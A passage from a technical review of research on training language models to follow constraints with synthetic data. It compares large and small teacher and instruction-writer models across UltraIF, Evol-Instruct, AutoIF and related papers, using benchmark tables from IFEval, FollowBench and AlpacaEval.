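Two features of the pipeline help explain how a model can improve by training on its own output. First, if the model meets a constraint in two tries out of five, the filter keeps those two, and training on them makes success more likely on the first try. Second, the model writes its training responses under a prompt that tells it to follow every constraint strictly and skip introductions. During training it sees only the user's request, so it learns to do by default what it previously did when told to. Neither feature helps when all of the model's attempts fail a constraint, because the filter then has nothing to keep. A stronger model from the same family might have supplied a good response.

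Other methods have raised constraint scores without a stronger teacher. *I-SHEEP* (2024) had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 repeatedly generate and filter its own training data, and the model gained 8.88 points on IFEval in the rounds after the first. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) used self-supervised reinforcement learning and reported its largest IFEval gain, 21.6%, for the smallest model it tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Models can evidently improve at this skill by learning from themselves, but these results do not show that this works better than learning from a larger model. Testing that would require training the same student both ways.

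*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) directly compares larger teachers with siblings, which are copies of the student given further reinforcement learning. It uses a different training method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. On programming tests, a 4B student gained 7.7 points from a sibling and 0.75 from a 14B teacher. The sibling was better at programming than the 14B teacher, which may explain part of the difference.

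Their maths results separate size from ability more clearly. The table shows how far ahead of the student, a 1.5B model, each teacher started. The first column of numbers is calculated from the student's gain and the share of the gap it closed.

| Teacher | Initial lead over the student | Student's gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (sibling) | 17.0 | 12.0 | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 17.9 | 2.8 | 15.6% |
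| Skywork-7B | 31.0 | 6.3 | 20.2% |

The sibling and R1-Distill-7B were about equally good at maths, but the student gained more than four times as much from the sibling. Skywork-7B was by far the best of the three, yet the student gained half as much from it as from the sibling. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, a student can approach a teacher whose parameters are close enough to its own, but they have not established why training with the larger teachers stalls.

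Larger teachers sometimes worked well even in these experiments. A 1.7B student gained 22.8 points in maths from a 4B teacher that had been through reinforcement learning on maths, but only 2.1 from a 4B teacher that had not. A teacher's training can matter much more than its size. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) accordingly trains its teachers on instruction following before using them, and pairs one of its students with a sibling of the same size. The code and maths results from Zhao and colleagues may not carry over to UltraIF, where the task is to follow constraints and the student copies the teacher's whole responses. UltraIF's 8B teacher is similar to theirs, though, since both are the student's starting model after more training.

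### What seventeen times more data changed

An and colleagues next enlarged the 8B teacher's dataset to 175,000 items for SFT, followed by 20,000 for DPO. The table compares the resulting students with the teacher.

| Benchmark | Teacher (8B-Instruct) | Student, 10K SFT | Student, 175K SFT | Student, 175K SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval prompts, strict | 69.13 | 55.82 | 69.87 | 71.35 |
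| Multi-IF, turn 1 | 68.54 | 55.59 | 66.24 | 69.63 |
| Multi-IF, turn 3 | 51.26 | 28.07 | 42.19 | 46.86 |
| LiveBench | 57.10 | 46.60 | 51.40 | 56.00 |
| InfoBench | 81.33 | 77.78 | 79.20 | 80.70 |
| FollowBench | 63.41 | 55.88 | 59.93 | 62.55 |

The final student roughly matches its teacher, except in the third turn of Multi-IF, where it is 4.4 points behind. The extra data added 14 points to the strict IFEval score, while the choice of teacher made a difference of less than two. This fits the finding in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* that IFEval scores depend more on broad coverage than on careful selection. The larger set also drew on two new sources of requests and included multi-turn conversations, so quantity may not account for all 14 points.

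Data from an 8B model is also cheaper. If the cost of a response rises in proportion to the parameter count, the 8B model can write almost nine responses for the price of one from the 70B model, and 175,000 items cost about twice as much as 10,000 from the larger teacher. The student trained on the 175,000 items scores 16 points higher on strict IFEval after SFT, but it is still behind on InfoBench, at 79.20 against 81.91, and DPO does not close the gap. The 8B teacher itself scores only 81.33 on InfoBench, which suggests that more of its data would not have helped much. No run used 175,000 items from the 70B model, so the comparison at equal size stops at 10,000.

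In a separate test, An and colleagues added multi-turn data to the 8B teacher's 10,000-item set and reported scores of 79.86 on InfoBench and 54.20 on LiveBench after SFT. Their main results give exactly the same scores for the 8B teacher's student after DPO without the multi-turn data. The gains printed beside the multi-turn scores, 1.18 and 5.10 points, would instead imply scores of 78.96 and 51.70. The most likely explanation is a copying error in the multi-turn test, which would not affect the comparison between teachers. If the error is in the main results instead, the 8B teacher's lead on LiveBench after DPO would be smaller than it appears.

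Filtering mattered at least as much as the choice of teacher. When An and colleagues did not use the evaluation questions to filter responses, scores fell by 3.35 to 5.36 points, and the drop grew as the composer added more constraints. So even imperfect yes/no judgments from a language model remove enough bad examples to be useful. Three rounds of added constraints worked best, but improved results by only 0.7 to 1.7 points.

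UltraIF also discards much less data than AutoIF. Its pass rate was 85% for SFT data and 60% for DPO data, compared with 20% and 26% for AutoIF, and An and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost of a given amount of data by a factor of three to five. They credit the composer, which was trained on real requests and so should produce fewer absurd combinations. But a lenient checker would also raise the pass rate, and in UltraIF the same model writes and checks each response.

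### Maths, code and conversation

The student matched its teacher on following constraints, but not on everything else. The table now includes all of LiveBench, not just its instruction-following part.

| Model | HumanEval (code) | GSM8K (maths) | Arena-Hard | LiveBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.24 | 80.80 | 18.30 | 25.90 |
| AutoIF | 46.34 | 51.50 | 9.20 | 17.50 |
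| UltraIF, 10K SFT | 43.90 | 48.60 | 12.20 | 21.30 |
| UltraIF, 10K SFT and DPO | 47.56 | 48.10 | 16.00 | 21.70 |
| UltraIF, 175K SFT | 52.44 | 66.70 | 16.00 | 22.80 |
| UltraIF, 175K SFT and DPO | 55.49 | 68.00 | 31.40 | 23.10 |

With the full dataset, the student remains about 10 points behind its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on code and 13 points behind on maths. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, all the UltraIF students score within about 1.3 points of the teacher, so they do not seem to lack general reasoning ability. More data helped with maths in particular, raising the score by 18 points after SFT. Much of the larger set comes from OpenHermes, a broad collection of synthetic instructions, and its subject matter may have improved maths more than the added constraints did.

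Arena-Hard shows the opposite pattern. The final student's win rate is 31.4%, well above its teacher's 18.3%, and nearly half of that came from the last stage of DPO. A student can therefore beat its teacher when GPT-4 is the judge while still being worse at maths and coding. The two 10K rows omit the teacher's name, so we can't tell from them whether the 70B model would have produced a better all-round student than the 8B model did.

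## Do small models write better constraints than large ones?

The UltraIF experiments kept the constraint writer fixed and changed the model that wrote and checked the responses. In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead had a small model and a large one write instructions, then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer both sets. Students trained on the small model's instructions usually followed constraints better, mostly by a few points.

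This design isolates the effect of the instruction writer far better than the AutoIF comparison between GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B. One model wrote all the responses, so the models trained on the small writer's instructions can't have done better because their response generator was easier to imitate. The responses still differed, since the same model answers a harder request differently, but the instructions caused that difference.

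### Three ways to write instructions

In the Evol-Instruct setting, the model makes an existing request harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more specific or asking for several steps of reasoning. For general requests, it also writes rarer requests on similar topics. Only one of these five methods explicitly adds a constraint. Hui and colleagues applied the methods in a fixed order, so both models used the same method on each request. Given "Give three tips for staying healthy", Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote a request for actionable tips that suit a moderate lifestyle and fit into a daily routine. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a request for evidence-based tips for someone with a busy schedule, little time for exercise and a restrictive diet.

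The AutoIF setting is closer to a test of constraint writing alone. As in the original pipeline, the writer produces both the constraints and the code that screens them. The 8B writer ended with 780 constraints and the 70B writer with 420, so Hui and colleagues drew 420 at random from the larger set. They joined each constraint to 16 ShareGPT requests and trained on all 6,720 resulting items for each writer, without using the code to filter responses. The writer therefore also acted as checker, but only in selecting constraints.

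Auto Evol-Instruct requires the writer model to generate ways to make each request harder, choose among them and carry out its own plan, without a list of methods to work from.

### How much the small writer helped

The table shows the AutoIF results, with strict prompt-level scores for IFEval.

| Student | IFEval, 70B writer | IFEval, 8B writer | FollowBench, 70B writer | FollowBench, 8B writer |
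|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.85 | 43.62 | 45.83 | 48.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.71 | 41.04 | 37.44 | 46.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.96 | 42.51 | 40.78 | 50.19 |
| Qwen2-7B | 41.96 | 44.92 | 53.56 | 57.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.17 | 50.09 | 62.31 | 61.69 |
| InternLM2-7B | 46.21 | 47.50 | 54.33 | 60.64 |

Students trained on the 8B writer's constraints score higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The 8B writer's average lead is 2.0 points on IFEval and 5.0 on FollowBench. The one exception is the strongest student, Qwen2.5-7B, on FollowBench, where the 8B writer still leads on the two hardest of the five levels.

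The large FollowBench gains may not be specific to constraints. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.8 and 9.4 points on FollowBench, but they also gained 7.5 and 9.7 points on the GSM8K maths test, and format constraints are unlikely to teach arithmetic. On IFEval they gained only 3.3 and 0.6 points. Perhaps the 8B writer's data made these untuned models better at answering requests of any kind, which would also raise their FollowBench scores.

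In the Evol-Instruct setting, Hui and colleagues compared a small and a large writer from each of the Llama-3.1 and Qwen2 families, testing each pair on six students. Students trained on the small writer's data scored higher on strict IFEval in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 2.4 points in both families. Rewriting the requests seems to have mattered more than which model rewrote them. Llama-3-8B scored 23.1 after training on the original data, 33.8 with the 70B writer and 35.5 with the 8B writer, though new responses may account for some of the increase. In Auto Evol-Instruct, three Llama students gained 8.9, 1.5 and 1.1 points from the smaller writer.

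A two-point lead on IFEval is only 11 prompts, so most of these results would mean little alone. Their consistency is stronger evidence, but not as strong as the number of students makes it seem, because every student in a comparison trained on the same two datasets, and one lucky dataset would raise all their scores. There are only four independent pairs of datasets, two from Evol-Instruct and one from each of the other settings. The small writer was ahead on average in all four, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

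### Do large models write less varied instructions?

Hui and colleagues suggest that large models do worse because they follow instructions too well. When asked to add a constraint, a large model puts most of its probability on one continuation, so it keeps producing similar constraints. A small model spreads its probability over more continuations, so its constraints vary more.

Three kinds of evidence come from comparing an 8B writer model with a 70B one. In the Evol-Instruct setting, the 8B writer gave its most probable token a lower probability than the 70B writer did. In the AutoIF setting, more of the 8B writer's constraints were far in meaning from their nearest neighbour, as measured by the distance between vectors representing each constraint. Finally, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated the difficulty of the rewritten requests from 0 to 100. After one round of rewriting, the general requests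 averaged 66.4 with the 8B writer and 52.9 with the 70B writer, up from 27.6 for the originals.

These measurements fit the explanation, but they don't show that variety caused the better scores. Showing this would take an experiment that changes the variety of the constraints while keeping the writer the same.

Model size may also not be the main reason for narrow output. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the average number of plausible next tokens a model has. For a response of N tokens whose distribution has entropy H, it equals exp(H/N). Instruction tuning and related training cut it by a factor of two to five, a much larger effect than model size had. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found that a 3B base model gave varied answers, while its instruction-tuned version gave nearly uniform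 ones. Both Llama models that Hui and colleagues used as writers were instruction-tuned, so how Meta tuned each one could matter as much as its size.

Other comparisons between models of about 8B and 70B agree with theirs. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), an 8B model gave its top choice a probability of 9.0%, against 17.1% for a 70B model. A 405B model gave its top choice about the same probability as the 70B model, 17.4%, but kept more of the unlikely choices. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found that Llama's 70B model had sharper preferences among multiple-choice answers than its 8B model, but that Qwen2.5-32B had much sharper ones than Qwen2.5-72B. A developer therefore can't assume that the smaller of two models will write more varied constraints.

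Variety also has little value if much of the output is unusable. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted differences only among outputs that met a quality standard. By this measure, larger models were more diverse in both programs and stories, although the wording of their stories varied slightly less. Smaller models produced more distinct programs per parameter, so they may be a more efficient source of variety. Hui and colleagues screened for quality only in the AutoIF setting, where more constraints passed from the 8B model than from the 70B model, but the 8B model had also written the screening programs.

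### Would a higher temperature fix it?

If narrow output were the only problem, developers could keep the large model and raise its temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. Hui and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 in their main experiments. In an appendix, they tried six temperatures on programming tasks, with Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The table gives the student's scores on two programming tests.

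| Writer's temperature | HumanEval, 70B writer | HumanEval, 8B writer | MBPP, 70B writer | MBPP, 8B writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 37.20 | 39.63 | 33.40 | 36.40 |
| 0.1 | 36.59 | 37.80 | 36.40 | 37.60 |
| 0.3 | 38.41 | 39.63 | 35.20 | 37.80 |
| 0.5 | 35.98 | 37.80 | 33.40 | 35.80 |
| 0.7 | 35.98 | 39.02 | 36.00 | 32.80 |
| 0.9 | 34.76 | 40.24 | 33.00 | 35.80 |

The small writer scored higher in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was MBPP at temperature 0.7, the setting used in the main experiments, where it lost by 3.2 points. Hui and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the small writer wins at every temperature. Raising the 70B writer's temperature to 0.9 gave its lowest score on both tests.

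The greedy results are a problem for the proposed mechanism. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, whether its probability is 40% or 90%, so how widely a model spreads its probability doesn't affect the output. Yet the 8B writer still leads by 2.4 and 3.0 points. If that lead is real, it must come from which tokens the 8B model ranks first, which might, for example, produce harder rewrites. The lead on HumanEval is only four problems out of 164, so it could also be chance.

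These tests may not carry over to constraints. Each programming task gets its own rewrite, so 20,000 different tasks already guarantee some variety. In AutoIF, the model writes 50 constraints at a time from the same few dozen examples, so a narrow distribution would lead more directly to repetition. The appendix has no temperature test for that setting.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that temperature could make a large writer behave like a small one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that raising the temperature over whole outputs increases the effective number of different outputs but never changes their order of probability. If a 70B model is more likely to write a word limit than a rhyme scheme, it still will be at a higher temperature. In practice, developers apply temperature token by token, which can have somewhat different effects.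 A higher temperature can also reduce quality. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, a temperature of 1.5 made a 3B model's answers more varied but worse, and the loss of quality outweighed the benefit of having more answers to choose from.

### When the instructions become too hard

Evol-Instruct can rewrite its own output repeatedly. Hui and colleagues ran three rounds with each writer model and trained Llama-3-8B on the result of each. The difficulty ratings are for general requests, and the IFEval scores are strict and prompt-level.

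| Round | Difficulty, 70B writer | IFEval, 70B writer | Difficulty, 8B writer | IFEval, 8B writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 66.4 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 68.2 | 32.5 | 77.6 | 36.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 35.1 | 82.4 | 33.1 |

In the third round, the 8B writer lost its lead and fell behind. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated nearly 70% of the writer's general requests "very hard", and Hui and colleagues attribute the drop to having too many such requests. HumanEval scores also fell, from 48.8 to 44.5, but maths scores kept rising.

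Difficulty can't fully explain how well the students perform, though. The 8B writer's first round and the 70B writer's second round are similarly difficult, with ratings of 66.4 and 68.2, but their students' IFEval scores differ by three points. The 70B writer's second round was also much harder than its first but didn't produce a better student.

A problem may be rated highly partly because it is confusing. One original maths problem is to find what a babysitter paid $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. The 8B writer's version adds a 15% weekend bonus "for every hour worked" and a further 5% if the babysitter finishes on schedule. This version is harder mainly because it has no clear answer, since it doesn't specify whether the job finished on schedule or whether 50 minutes earns any of the hourly bonus.

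Small students also benefited less from the smaller writer. Hui and colleagues trained seven Qwen2.5 models, this time with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writing the responses. On strict IFEval, the 0.5B student scored 18.5 with the 70B writer and 17.4 with the 8B writer, a difference of six prompts. The 1.5B student scored 28.8 and 28.5, a difference of two prompts. Students of 3B and above scored higher with the 8B writer, by about one point for the 3B and 7B students and by two to three for the 14B, 32B and 72B students. Hui and colleagues suggest that the smallest students could not understand the harder requests. That is plausible for general requests, but the same students did better with the 8B writer on maths and code.

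### Choosing instructions without training on them

To find useful instructions in a set that has become too hard, Hui and colleagues adapt an existing measure called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD:

IFD = L(A|Q) / L(A)

Q is the instruction, A is the response and L is a model's average loss per token. L(A|Q) is the loss on the response when the model sees the instruction, and L(A) is the loss when it doesn't. A low IFD means that the instruction makes the response easy to predict, so the model has little to learn from the example. A high IFD may mean that the example is instructive, but also that the instruction is too confusing to help. Their instruction complex-aware version, IC-IFD, therefore divides by the loss on the instruction itself:

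IC-IFD = L(A|Q) / (L(Q) × L(A))

Suppose two examples both have L(A|Q) = 1.6 and L(A) = 2, so each has an IFD of 0.8. If their instructions have losses of 2 and 4, their IC-IFD scores are 0.4 and 0.2, and the filter ranks the example with the more predictable instruction higher.

Hui and colleagues used IC-IFD to select a quarter of the general requests from the 8B writer's third round. Llama-3-8B trained on that quarter scored 34.0 on strict IFEval and 38.8 on loose, compared with 33.1 and 36.4 when trained on the full set. Filtering by ordinary IFD instead lowered the strict score to 30.9. But the unfiltered second round gave 36.8 and 40.3, so stopping a round earlier worked better than filtering the third round with IC-IFD.

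The score also depends on wording, so an easy request phrased oddly can have a higher loss than a hard maths question in plain words. Removing the least predictable instructions, without considering the responses, gave the worst result, 27.9. IC-IFD may be more useful for ordinary data. When Hui and colleagues used each score to select 5% to 15% of the original Alpaca requests, a GPT-4 judge preferred the students trained on the IC-IFD selections to those trained on the IFD selections.

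Another approach is to adjust the difficulty while the student trains. *SEIF* (2026) trains the instruction writer alongside the student, so that requests become harder as the student improves. Students from 1.5B to 14B improved, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gaining 3.9 points on IFEval, and scores fell when the writer stopped adapting. *Instructions are all you need* increases the difficulty without changing the writer. It splits a request with several constraints into a series that starts with one constraint and adds one at a time, and the student did worse without this sequence. For planning tasks, *PlanningBench* (2026) draws constraints from basic, medium and hard pools, using more of the harder ones as generation proceeds. With methods like these, how well the constraints fit the student can matter more than the size of the model that wrote them.

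### Does the result hold up elsewhere?

*Tag-Evol* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the closest replication, supports only part of the original finding. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to rewrite maths problems, and the 72B model to write all the responses. The table gives the students' GSM8K scores.

| Method | 7B writer | 72B writer |
|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 68.3 | 66.1 |
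| Auto Evol-Instruct | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| Tag-Evol, tags from the 7B model | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| Tag-Evol, tags from the 72B model | 69.2 | 69.3 |

With Evol-Instruct's fixed methods, the small model leads by 2.2 points. With Auto Evol-Instruct, which requires the model to devise its own methods, the large model is slightly ahead, contrary to Hui and colleagues' finding. Wang and colleagues reason that rewriting to a given plan takes little ability, while making the plan takes more. All of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the test contains no constraints of the kind IFEval checks.

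Tag-Evol gives the writer model tags, which are short labels for skills or topics that it must work into a request. Tags from the 72B model gave slightly better results with either writer model. UltraIF divides the work similarly, training its 8B composer on constraints that a 70B model extracted. In both pipelines, the large model does a limited amount of work at the start, and a small model can then write as many instructions as the developer wants.

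Evidence from other kinds of rewriting suggests that stronger models help more when the result has to be exact. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that models larger than about 1B parameters brought little further benefit when rephrasing web text. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), a model turns a reasoning problem into a series of simpler ones that must stay faithful to it, and stronger models such as GPT-5-mini produced better students. Adding a format constraint to a ShareGPT request is closer to rephrasing web text, since the constraint has no original meaning to preserve, while writing a constraint that has to make sense with a particular request is closer to simplifying reasoning problems.

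### Why GPT-4 could still be the better teacher

GPT-4's success as an AutoIF teacher seems to conflict with an advantage for small writers, but GPT-4 did all three jobs there. Hui and colleagues gave both writers the same response generator, skipped the response filter and equalised the amount of data, which removed most of the ways GPT-4 could have helped. The benchmarks also differ, since GPT-4's lead was on IFEval alone, while the 8B writer's lead was larger on FollowBench.

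GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B also differ in more than size. In *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had six models write both instructions and responses for the same student, Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much of the gap between that base model and Meta's Instruct version each dataset closed. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, GPT-4o's data closed 46.1% of the gap and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's closed 40.1%, but data from the 8B, 70B and 405B Llama models closed only 6.2%, 6.5% and 7.4%. A fifty-fold increase in size within the Llama family made far less difference than switching to another family. Neither benchmark checks constraints, and Kim and colleagues did not filter the data, so the same numbers would not apply to AutoIF. Still, they show how GPT-4 could be a much better all-purpose teacher than Qwen2-72B even if an 8B model writes constraints as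 well as a 70B model from the same family.

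## Do responses from a stronger model train a better student?

Kim and colleagues changed the instructions along with the responses, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of the response generator. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave different generators the same instructions. Larger generators often produced better students, but in several model families a medium-sized model did better than a larger one. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so they measure general response quality, not constraint adherence. The generators rank differently in experiments that also include IFEval scores.

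### Twenty response generators

Xu and colleagues drew 100,000 instructions from Magpie, a synthetic dataset, and had 19 open models answer all of them. They compared GPT-4, the twentieth generator, on a different set. They used supervised fine-tuning to train five untuned students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each generator's responses separately. A student's average score is the mean of its Arena-Hard win rate and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled rate includes a statistical correction to reduce the judge's preference for longer answers.

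Xu and colleagues' main finding, which they call the Larger Models' Paradox, is that a larger response generator does not always produce a better student than a smaller one from the same family. In their examples, Gemma-2-9b is a better teacher than Gemma-2-27b, Llama-3.1-70B is better than Llama-3.1-405B, and Qwen2.5-7B is better than Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives average scores for these generators and for Qwen2.5-72B, calculated from the results in the paper's appendix. The last row shows a larger student that they tested separately.

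| Student | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 27B | Llama-3.1 70B | Llama-3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 13.6 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
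| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.6 | 25.2 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 30.3 |

Each of the three teacher pairs fits the paradox for four of the five small students. The Gemma pair reverses it for Gemma-2-2B, and the Llama and Qwen pairs reverse it for Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B. For the 8B student, the Llama and Qwen pairs fit the paradox and the Gemma pair reverses it.

Qwen2.5-72B beat both smaller Qwen2.5 models in the table for all six students, and Llama-3.1-70B beat Llama-3.1-8B for all six, so these results don't support a general preference for small generators. Increasing generator size usually helped, but in some families it stopped helping beyond a certain point.

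Many of the gaps are also small enough to be due to chance. To measure random variation, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B on four random samples of 80,000 instructions from the same 100,000. Its average scores ranged from 12.4 to 13.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so a gap between two scores is unlikely to be chance only if it exceeds roughly 1.2 points. The true threshold is probably higher, because any two of the samples share most of their instructions. Among the small students, no gap in the Llama or Qwen2.5 pair exceeds 1.2 points, but three students scored 1.4 to 1.7 points higher with Gemma-2-9b than with Gemma-2-27b. The evidence that a larger generator does harm is therefore strongest for Gemma. For Llama, it is safer to conclude that the 405B model brought no clear benefit over the 70B model, despite having nearly six times as many parameters.

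Some students learned best from the instruction-tuned version of themselves. Gemma-2-2B scored 12.9 with responses from Gemma-2-2b-it, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.8 with responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both higher than their scores with Qwen2.5-72B. Other students learned poorly from their own tuned versions. Qwen2-1.5B scored 1.8 with its Instruct version, the second-lowest result among its 19 generators. Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.2 with its Instruct version, less than half of what it scored with Qwen2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues attribute the paradox to poor compatibility between the larger generators and the students, and propose choosing a generator using a score that accounts for compatibility.

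### GPT-4's poor result and response length

For GPT-4, Xu and colleagues used a second set of 100,000 instructions, some written by people and some synthetic. The student is Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B throughout.

| Response generator | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.20 | 21.01 | 13.1 | 16.15 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 16.09 | 13.70 | 13.7 | 14.90 |
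| Gemma-2-27b | 13.93 | 13.31 | 12.4 | 13.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.50 | 14.33 | 10.6 | 12.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.52 | 10.10 | 8.3 | 8.91 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.55 | 10.68 | 6.7 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4 | 6.63 | 5.70 | 4.8 | 5.72 |

The model family matters more here than size. As a teacher, Qwen2.5-72B leads Qwen2.5-7B by 4.1 points, but both are well ahead of the two 70B Llama models, and GPT-4 comes last. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 writes shorter responses than the open models, that its student does too, and that the judges prefer longer responses.

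The two AlpacaEval columns suggest that length is only a small part of the explanation. Correcting for length raises the win rate of GPT-4's student from 5.70 to 6.63 and that of Gemma-2-9b's student from 13.70 to 16.09, an increase of about a sixth in each case. Short answers therefore seem to hurt both students about equally, yet the Gemma student wins more than twice as often. The correction narrows the gap between the students of Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4 from 15.3 points to 12.6, so length explains less than a fifth of it. Length could explain more of the gap on Arena-Hard, where Xu and colleagues report only uncorrected win rates.

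Across the generators tested on the Magpie instructions, a generator's average response length had a rank correlation of 0.59 with its students' scores, where 1 means identical rankings. Longer responses may train better students because they contain more content, not just because they are longer.

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) cut responses from Qwen2.5-72B so that none was longer than those from Llama-3.3-70B. The student's average over nine benchmarks barely changed, from 0.400 to 0.404. However, they set Llama's context window to 8,192 tokens, the same as the student's in training, so the cut may mostly have removed text that the student could not have used.

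Another possibility is that the GPT-4 responses were dated. Xu and colleagues list GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as one generator, available since March 2023, while the Qwen2.5 models came out in September 2024. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, the newer GPT-4o was the best teacher on the same two benchmarks. The low score is also weak evidence about GPT-4 as a teacher of constraints, since in AutoIF its student was far ahead on IFEval.

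### Picking the best of five responses

Xu and colleagues also had Gemma-2-9b write five responses to each instruction. They used a reward model, which is trained to score responses by quality, to pick the best and worst of the five. The table gives average scores for students trained on each selection.

| Student | Worst of five | Ordinary sampling | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 12.0 | 13.8 | 13.9 |
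| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1 | 16.8 | 17.4 |

Choosing the best response raised scores by 0.2 and 0.7 points over ordinary sampling, both within random variation, while choosing the worst lowered them by 1.8 and 1.6 points. Among responses from one good teacher, avoiding bad ones therefore seems to matter more than finding excellent ones. The difference between choosing the best and the worst, about two points, is small compared with the ten-point gap between the students of Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.

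A better reward model might have shown a larger effect. ArmoRM, which chose the responses, was the least successful of three at ranking generators by how well their students did. The result also doesn't carry over to constraints such as word limits, which a response either meets or breaks. In UltraIF, removing the filter lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

### The same teachers on win rates and IFEval

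Feuer and Hegde had six models answer prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Base on 250,000 conversations from each. They tested each resulting student on both AlpacaEval 2, reported as length-controlled win rates, and IFEval, reported as strict prompt-level scores.

| Response generator | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0 | 37 |
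| Jamba-1.5-Mini (52B) | 25.1 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 38 |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3 | 29 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.4 | 28 |

Qwen2.5-72B's student wins almost twice as often on AlpacaEval as Llama-3.1-8B's, but the two score about the same on IFEval, where each score has a margin of error of about four points. Jamba's student is second on AlpacaEval and last on IFEval. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is only 0.2. A developer who used the win rates that Xu and colleagues report to choose a teacher for constraint data could easily pick a poor one.

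Three papers show much the same pattern for large and small Llama teachers. Xu and colleagues and Feuer and Hegde both found that the 8B Llama student had higher win rates with the 70B teacher than with the 8B one. In UltraIF, the 70B teacher's student also did better on the benchmarks that GPT-4 judges. On tests that code can score, the advantage disappeared or reversed. In Feuer and Hegde's experiment, the 8B teacher's student scored 38 on IFEval and the 70B teacher's student scored 34. The 8B teacher's student also led on Multi-IF in UltraIF. The IFEval gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the larger Llama teaches checkable constraints better. All these students were Llama base models, so the 8B teacher had the advantage of being a tuned version of the student.

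As in AutoIF, the teachers' own scores were a poor guide to their students'. Feuer and Hegde note that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are almost tied on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, yet their students are 16 points apart. Across six benchmarks, the higher-scoring teacher on a test produced the higher-scoring student on it only half the time, no more often than chance. However, the students closely copied their teachers' formatting, including how often they used bold text and headings. This could help explain why the students' win rates vary so much with the teacher while their knowledge scores on MMLU-Pro stay between 29 and 33.

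Neither experiment trained on constrained instructions or filtered out responses that broke a constraint. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes more relevant tests, on models that carry out long coding tasks. Poolside added behavioural requirements to the tasks' system messages, such as limits on tools or a required output format, and had teacher models produce solutions that met them. Without training on these solutions, more than half of the tasks earned no reward during reinforcement learning, because the model broke a requirement before its coding work was evaluated. Poolside varied the teacher, the number of requirements and the strictness of filtering, and reports improvements in both constraint adherence and task completion. The report doesn't give scores for individual teachers, so it doesn't show whether a stronger teacher helped.

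### Preference pairs from weak models

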